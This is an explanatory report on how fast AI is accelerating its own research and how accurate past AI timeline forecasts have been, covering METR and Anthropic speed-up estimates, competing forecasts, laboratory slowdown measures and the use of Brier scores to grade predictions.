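Models get better because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that use that power more efficiently. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. AI can speed up the search for better methods, but it can't make chips arrive much sooner. To double the total to four, better methods would have to contribute three units instead of one. Cotra estimates that better methods must now be arriving about 2.5 to three times as fast, and she widens the range to two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the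 size and causes of the speed-up.

Finding methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, and gives the two inputs equal importance:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experimental computing power)

If computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that has made discoveries faster for months has also used up the easy ones faster, so it needs still more labor to keep up the pace. She guesses that AI now gives Anthropic's researchers about ten times as much labor.

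She asks readers to imagine each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth far more than nine extra colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, close to her figure. But people often misjudge how much AI helps them, and in the study that Patel cited to Amodei, developers who felt faster were actually slower. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed. She says the true number could be substantially higher or lower. Her estimate also depends heavily on her formula. If experiments could not go ahead at all without more chips, no amount of labor would double the rate of discovery.

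Ten times as much labor would not cut a six-year problem to seven months, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and each new idea would take more work than the last.

According to Patel, Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August, but that shows how much they used AI, not how much it achieved.

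A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with Claude's share of the work. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, output would rise by a factor of only 1.35. The real gain could be much larger, since researchers can hand over tasks they would never have had time for, and Claude may also speed up work it doesn't lead. Its share was also rising fast, although in August it was still little more than a quarter.

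### Why Patel changed his mind

In 2025, Patel argued that AI's poor learning on the job would hold it back for years, and earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months. He expected automated research to then produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

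He still doesn't think today's models can learn on the job, but he now thinks AI research may be one of the jobs that need this ability least.

Patel's example is mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI can prove things but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a proof that leads to no further ideas is worth little to them, but a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. AI could therefore make useful progress by working through thousands of minor ideas.

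He also thinks that AI researchers overlook useful combinations of existing ideas. His example, from a conversation with Sholto Douglas, is the transformer. Researchers had recognized the value of attention before the transformer paper came out in 2017, and Douglas believes somebody could have invented the design two years earlier. A persistent system that knew all the relevant papers might have combined the ideas sooner. This is easier to say in hindsight, because people don't count the combinations that looked just as promising in 2015 but failed.

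Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measurement that a system can't cheat. Patel replied with several measurements. Developers already test how well a model predicts text it has not seen. They could also test how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also cited a study he did with a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improved mostly through filtering and generating more of it, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

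The video game test comes closest to lasting learning, because people still pick up new games much faster than AI does. A laboratory could run it thousands of times a day and reward any change that helped. But mastering a game in an afternoon is different from remembering in June why a client rejected a cut in January. Lasting learning is therefore only partly the kind of problem that Patel argues AI should be good at solving.

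Patel expects a general improvement to cover the rest. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming and turned out to be useful in many other fields. He thinks that if AI researchers made as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, the result would be more general in the way people are. An AI as good as the best experts in every field would almost certainly meet criterion (c), learning any white-collar job as well as a person does. In effect, he has moved his date for (c) from 2032 to 2030 or earlier, though he thinks AI still lacks the ability.

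### Can AI find a new method?

Patel's argument works best for improvements to existing methods. Charlie O'Neill, who co-wrote *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, said on Patel's podcast in September that he doubts current systems can invent a new paradigm. Many people assume that once AI is even 0.1% better than every human researcher, a company can run a million copies and overcome any obstacle. O'Neill said the outcome depends on how far the transformer and reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If they are far from it, a million copies might perfect the current approach without finding a better one.

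In the same discussion, John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that a model that writes vastly more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because the researcher is then held up wherever the model has poor judgment or can't check its own work. Each new model removes some of these obstacles and amazes people for about a month, then starts to seem dumb. He finds it hard to predict how many more times this will happen.

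Lambert thinks the shift could make good ideas more valuable than good execution, since agents will do so much of the engineering. For lasting memory, this would favor routes where people have already supplied the main idea and each attempt can be scored. Agents can already try out different ways of filing notes, tune the software around a model, or test a larger version of Google's sleep method. Sutton and Javed's learning rule needs somebody to train a new kind of large model from scratch, so a lack of computing power and of willingness to take the risk may hold it back more than a lack of labor. If Sutskever is right that a basic principle is missing, O'Neill's doubt applies fully.

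Acceleration may therefore bring forward criterion (b), improvement over months by any means, more reliably than it brings forward (c).

### Does each discovery pay for the next?

The largest remaining disagreement is about whether research will keep getting faster. In November, Patel asked Kokotajlo and Erdil about this. According to his summary, Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%.

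Erdil explained that they disagree about the software-only singularity, a scenario in which a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and little new data from the outside world. Its AI finds more efficient methods, which produce better AI, and the loop continues long enough that a decade of progress might fit into six months.

The loop speeds up if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder, and slows down if it doesn't. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much work to find as the last one, and each makes AI researchers three times as productive. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes eight and the third a little over five. With a productivity gain of only 1.5 times, the second takes 16 months and the third about 21. A moderate difference in the productivity gain, which nobody has measured well, therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. In the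 fast case, any number of improvements would take less than three years in total, so something must eventually break the pattern. Erdil doubts that it would last for the many orders of magnitude that the scenario requires.

Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly", leaving systems that learn fast from all sorts of experience. He thinks lasting learning would be one result of the intelligence explosion, so it doesn't have to come first.

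Although Erdil gives a late date for full automation, he is not skeptical of AI in general. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His odds and Kokotajlo's are also closer than they look. To move from 20% to 50%, someone would need evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. A year in which the speed-up clearly grew could provide that evidence.

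Researchers outside the companies tend to be more doubtful. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research by itself, but academics were more skeptical than laboratory staff that explosive growth would follow. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

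### New forecasts, and a delay at Anthropic

METR's assessment surprised even people who expected rapid progress. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the chance of AI speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions. Mowshowitz was surprised by this reaction, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

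The group changed its forecasts within days. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had already moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update by Lifland and colleagues changed little. On November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

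| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up from each gain in benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labor gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

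The methods agree to within about 18 months, but this is weaker support than five independent forecasts would be. Most use data from Anthropic, so a mistake about Anthropic's pace could shift several dates at once. METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on the group. The full model's date gets later if its runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because that figure suggests slower growth.

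The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system could do all white-collar work and could presumably learn a new job, so these forecasters should give criterion (c) at least the same odds of being met by then.

Other forecasts were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government would arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

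All these forecasts depend on companies continuing at full speed. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out measures Anthropic was taking to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the two that affect research speed. Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

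Steps this short would probably not move the date much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the plan a step in the right direction that did not go far enough, and argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse.

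## How accurate have past predictions about AI been?

Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree by a decade or more despite seeing much the same evidence. One way to choose between them is to check whose past predictions came true. People have made dated predictions about AI since 1950, when Alan Turing guessed how well machines would imitate human conversation by 2000. Since 2021, several contests have made such predictions easier to check by fixing the questions and closing dates in advance.

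### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 257 published predictions, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. These dates often differed by 50 years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they too had tended to give dates about 15 to 25 years ahead.

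Such a date is convenient for a researcher because it is close enough to make the work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to check during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

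Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but that finding came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive* explains that the data don't record who was an expert. One column gives the method behind each prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options, and Armstrong and Sotala apparently took that label to mean that the predictor was an expert. As a result, predictions by Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appear in both the expert and non-expert groups.

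Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession and found that 54% of those made by people working specifically on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, but the people trying to build general AI were among the most optimistic. They may have known more than outsiders or overestimated their own projects.

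Surveys depend less on who chooses to publish a prediction. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times, and according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researchers' median date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but if one year's news could move the median that far, the 2022 estimate did not deserve much weight.

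A wait of 24 years still falls within Armstrong and Sotala's range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar answer from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2050, again 24 years away. The two surveys asked different people about different definitions, so the match may be chance.

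### Contests on test scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but it reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. Models also beat the forecast by about ten points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. But models did worse than expected at recognizing images that someone had altered to fool them, scoring 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%.

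The error in the MATH forecast depended heavily on timing. A single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and its developers happened to publish the result on the day the question closed. If they had published a day later, the forecast would have been too high.

Forecasts were generally more accurate the following year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting*, scored his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did slightly better than he did, but the contest's original forecasters again guessed much too low on MMLU. In the reasoning he published beforehand, Steinhardt had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that newer models would train on more data.

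In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were experts in these fields or superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting many kinds of events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of the 172 questions to be resolved. It includes the probabilities each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

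| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million metric tons in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was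 much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The correlations between the tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-term views to trust, which the organizers had hoped it would.

### The expert panel and the yearly survey

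LEAP asks similar questions at regular intervals, so readers can see how quickly its forecasts become outdated. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that they gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Spread evenly, the 2030 figure is about 4% a year. AI solved one of the problems in September 2026, a year after the survey closed.

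In the spring 2026 survey, the expert panel predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already most of the increase the panel had predicted by the end of the year.

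The panel's long-term views had moved much less. In two surveys nine months apart, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. An expert can reasonably treat a surprising test score as weak evidence about society in 2040, but this means a panel can make large short-term errors and still barely revise its forecast for the next 15 years.

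AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, runs a yearly survey on the year ahead. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered the first one between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so only some respondents knew about the large jump it represented. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with what happened. The starting values below include o3.

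| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
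| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores far more accurately than those of 2021 and 2022. They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, expected too little progress on two and expected too much on one. Some underestimated the top Cybench score because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before o3 were too low, and later ones were slightly too high.

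Their worst error was on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents were also overconfident. Many gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer, but only 58% of their revenue ranges did.

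Half of the survey's respondents expected machines to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy on benchmarks between these respondents and those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores matter, so a good record of predicting scores doesn't show whether Kokotajlo's or Erdil's timeline is right.

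### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most predictions because it describes events month by month. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) by calculating a pace for each measurable prediction. A pace of 100% means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%.

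The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was around $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The qualitative predictions were more accurate, including one that assistants able to operate a computer would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find many users.

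The overall grade depends on the graders' choices. Nearly half of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally would have raised the average from about 65% to 75%. The grade for coding time horizons depended on which version of the prediction they used. Progress was 66% as fast as on the graph that *AI 2027* originally published, which contained an error, but 104% as fast as on a corrected version.

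By August, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the improvement may come from what they counted. They thought the scenario was right about coding automation in early 2026 but wrong that, by the middle of the year, China would be merging its AI projects and the leading American company would have much tighter security. AI's contribution to research was also well behind schedule, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In October, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this gap has since narrowed, as *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up research on software methods 1.9-fold by the end of 2026.

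The people who wrote the scenario also produced both sets of grades. An independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, has a page for each prediction that lists the evidence for and against it and explains its status, so readers can check individual judgments.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On January 14, 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest time horizon METR had measured was four hours and 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. She gave a 20% chance each to a figure below 15 hours and one above about 40 hours.

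Cotra revised her forecast after about seven weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. She didn't trust the exact number because the test had few long tasks, but the model's results on those tasks impressed her. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours.

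Her guess of 100 hours may turn out to be further off than her original median. In November, The Information reported that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a horizon of 40 hours, her original median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and 100 hours is too high by a factor of 2.5. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then, but 40 hours was within the range she considered possible in January.

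Cotra also listed ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about a 20% chance. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored these predictions as of August 13 with help from two AI models.

| Task | Chance by end of 2026 | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
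| Organize a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close |
| Make a simple two-hour story game | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a new card game | 20% | Not yet |
| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far off |
| Make a short film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet |
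| Make a story game as good as admired human ones | 20% | Not yet |
| Write a paper that a top mathematics journal would publish | 20% | Done in spirit |

Her probabilities imply that about five of the ten milestones should happen by the end of the year, and about four had happened by mid-August. She judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI was far ahead of her forecast in mathematics but only on schedule in organizing events. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

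### Greenblatt's two revisions

Greenblatt changed his forecast twice in little over a year, in opposite directions. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029. He thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate to 15%, writing that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without the large jumps he had thought possible.

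He also forecast that horizons would double about every 170 days, reaching two working weeks around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives a horizon of about 16 hours in December 2026. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had already passed that point in May.

By spring 2026, he had raised his probability for the end of 2028 to just under 30%, slightly above where he had started (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026). Several new models had exceeded his expectations, and he had seen AI finish software projects that would take a person months. In these projects, the AI could write its own tests, run them cheaply and keep fixing whatever failed. He had expected horizons on such work to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but he now thought they were about 20 times as long.

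He had underestimated how much it helps AI when work is easy to check. Easy checking simplifies training and lets the model correct its own mistakes as it works. He thought AI's judgment was still poor, and improving much more slowly, in many fields where work is harder to check. His revisions in 2025 and 2026 could therefore both have been reasonable. Most of the surprise came from one kind of work, and he described his new probabilities as unstable.

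### The agent that does the taxes

In 2025, Douglas and Bricken told Patel that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. Patel explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that they meant an agent that could do someone's taxes from start to finish, deciding which costs were business expenses and asking the user only about the doubtful ones. Patel said he would bet against the forecast. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but not an agent that could complete a week-long project.

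Scores on OSWorld, the standard benchmark, tripled in 2025, which was faster progress than most forecasters expected. But as Epoch AI points out, OSWorld contains short tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, and an agent can do many of them without using the graphical interface. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, which makes scores hard to compare over time. OSWorld doesn't test whether an agent can keep work on a tax return organized for a week while waiting for email replies.

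Cotra's prediction about a birthday party is a closer test. In August 2026, she thought AI seemed to have every component skill, but she couldn't find a case of an agent organizing a party from start to finish. She wrote that it might be possible with more setup and expense than anyone would want for a child's party. She thought organizing a wedding was far beyond the agents of the time because they lacked reliability and judgment. She also thought she would have heard if one had managed it.

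With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the forecast by Douglas and Bricken looks wrong as stated. An agent may well have completed a simple tax return for someone, but they were predicting something people could rely on. Patel expected demonstrations but not dependable week-long work, which fits 2026 better so far, although it is too early to judge his 2028 date for the tax project.

### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on real use?

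Patel sums up the record by saying that AI becomes impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the skeptics predict. A common version of this idea is that forecasters underestimate how quickly AI will improve on benchmarks and overestimate how quickly it will be put to real-world use. The cases above only partly support it.

| Forecast | Benchmarks | Real-world use |
|---|---|---|
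| Steinhardt's contest, for 2022 | Mostly too slow | Not asked |
| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | Too slow | Too fast on climate technology |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | About right | Too slow on revenue; too fast on public concern |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Too fast on coding tests | Slightly too slow on revenue; too fast on valuation |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Mostly too fast | Much too slow on revenue |
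| Douglas and Bricken, for 2026 | Not asked | Too fast, on the evidence so far |

The claim about benchmarks was true in 2021 and 2022. By 2025, forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress, and they erred in both directions. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark score that year but underestimated revenue, which she expected to be about $17 billion. She noted that this was the opposite of the conventional wisdom.

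Whether AI revenue beat or missed a forecast also depends on how bold the forecast was. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series of the same name, finds that AI met his benchmark predictions. But Aschenbrenner had sketched AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year, and the most generous estimate for spring 2026 was around $60 billion. Revenue still grew faster than AI Digest's respondents expected.

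A better division is between how much people pay for AI and how much of a job it can do alone. Revenue can soar without agents that can run a project for a week, because millions of people can use AI for short tasks and check the results themselves. The evidence that people overestimate such agents is weaker than the saying implies, since it rests mainly on the forecast by Douglas and Bricken. Cotra expected the wedding to be beyond AI's abilities, and *AI 2027* correctly predicted that the first computer-using assistants would disappoint.

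### Which forecasts people remember

Before 1980, a handful of people publicly predicted human-level AI by dates that have since passed, and others still cite those predictions as proof that AI researchers are always too optimistic. In the 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people, and most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive until after 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database counts the survey as a single prediction.

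People are also more likely to hear about a forecast when it fails dramatically. Someone who read only Cotra's March 2026 post would conclude that she underestimates AI, but her forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks. Someone could cite Greenblatt's August 2025 post as evidence that AI progress is slowing, or his spring 2026 post as evidence that it is speeding up.

One way to avoid counting only the successes is to grade every forecast on a fixed list. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has published about ten predictions a year. It graded all 69 that it made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The grading can still be generous. The report had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard, and it counted this as correct because one Chinese model led a ranking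 for web development.

Forecasting contests have a different bias, because the questions that resolve fastest are scored first. The Forecasting Research Institute has answers to fewer than a quarter of its tournament questions, and the next group is due in 2030. Benchmarks produce clear scores every few months, but it takes much longer to find out whether AI can learn a job over half a year, so errors in forecasts about such abilities are recorded late or never.

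### Does a memory breakthrough resemble a test score?

Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether a prediction depends on grind or on insight. Grind means steady work and money, and people forecast it fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but their announced dates are rarely absurd. Insight means an idea nobody has had yet. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century mathematical problem, and experts seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. A proof made with AI appeared in November 2026, which shows that such problems can be solved suddenly.

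Of the three criteria, (b), improvement over months by any means, depends most on steady, incremental work. Companies can keep improving notes and retrieval, and researchers can measure the gains on benchmarks. The record of 2025 suggests that forecasters can predict benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead once a benchmark has a few years of history, but the memory benchmarks don't have that much history yet.

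Criterion (a), weights that update during use without forgetting, may depend on a single new method. Minerva's jump on MATH is the best example of how a forecast of one breakthrough can go wrong. Forecasters had predicted slightly too much progress as of the day before its developers published the result, and far too little as of the day after. With only one breakthrough to forecast, there are no other questions to average the error against.

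Criterion (c), learning any white-collar job as well as a person does, looks more like the tax project. It requires months of unsupervised work, much of it hard to check, and Greenblatt thinks AI is improving most slowly at the judgment such work needs. That is some reason to lean toward a later date than people at the laboratories give, but a weak one, because we can't tell from one apparently failed forecast about computer use how large the correction should be.

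Two published forecasts about memory can be checked directly in 2027. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, Kokotajlo explained that in *AI 2027* a company gives its model new training every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs. The first crude version appears in early 2027 and better ones by the middle of the year. If that part of the scenario ran at 75% of the predicted pace, the crude version would arrive around late summer 2027, but the 75% comes from indicators such as revenue and coding speed, none of which measures memory. The State of AI Report predicts that in 2027 an agent will halve its failure rate after a month of work without an upgrade to the underlying model. That would be a small version of (b), though the agent might achieve it just by keeping notes.

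## Why is it hard to tell whether such a forecast is well calibrated?

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely should occur. A single hit or miss therefore won't settle whether her probabilities deserve trust. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to check whether the daily retraining in *AI 2027* and the self-improving agent in the State of AI Report's forecast arrived on time, but judging the forecasters' calibration would take many more results.

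A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose it rains in a town on 60 of 200 days. One forecaster says 30% every morning and is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide when to take an umbrella. Another says 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. He says 10% on the other 150, and it rains on 15. He is just as well calibrated and much more informative. Someone who spread their probability for the arrival of continual learning evenly over the next 60 years might also be well calibrated, but would be little help to a company deciding whether to train new staff or wait for better AI.

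### What can one result show?

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against the outcome. The best-known one, the Brier score, is for a single event

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The score rewards both calibration and informativeness. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21 and her rival averages 0.09.

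Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that AI will meet criterion (b), improvement over months by any means, by a certain date, and Ben gives 20%. The date passes and AI hasn't met it. Ana's Brier score is 0.64 and Ben's is 0.04, where lower is better, so Ben looks 16 times better. Someone who had given 0% would have scored a perfect zero and beaten Ben, even if ruling the event out was reckless.

Ben gave the actual outcome an 80% chance and Ana gave it 20%, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favor Ben's number for this event by four to one. The result is much weaker evidence about whether Ana is overconfident in general. She will miss one time in five if events she calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and three times in ten if they happen only 70% of the time. A miss is only 1.5 times as likely when she is overconfident by this much as when she is well calibrated.

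The average score shows how much of the grade is luck. If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* scores on average

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

If *p* is the forecast probability and *q* is the true one, the forecaster's error adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected Brier score, and chance adds *q*(1 − *q*). When a forecaster says 80% and the true probability is 70%, the error adds only 0.01 on average, while chance adds 0.21. The score on any single event is either 0.04 or 0.64, so a difference of 0.01 is too small to detect from one result.

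### How many results would be enough?

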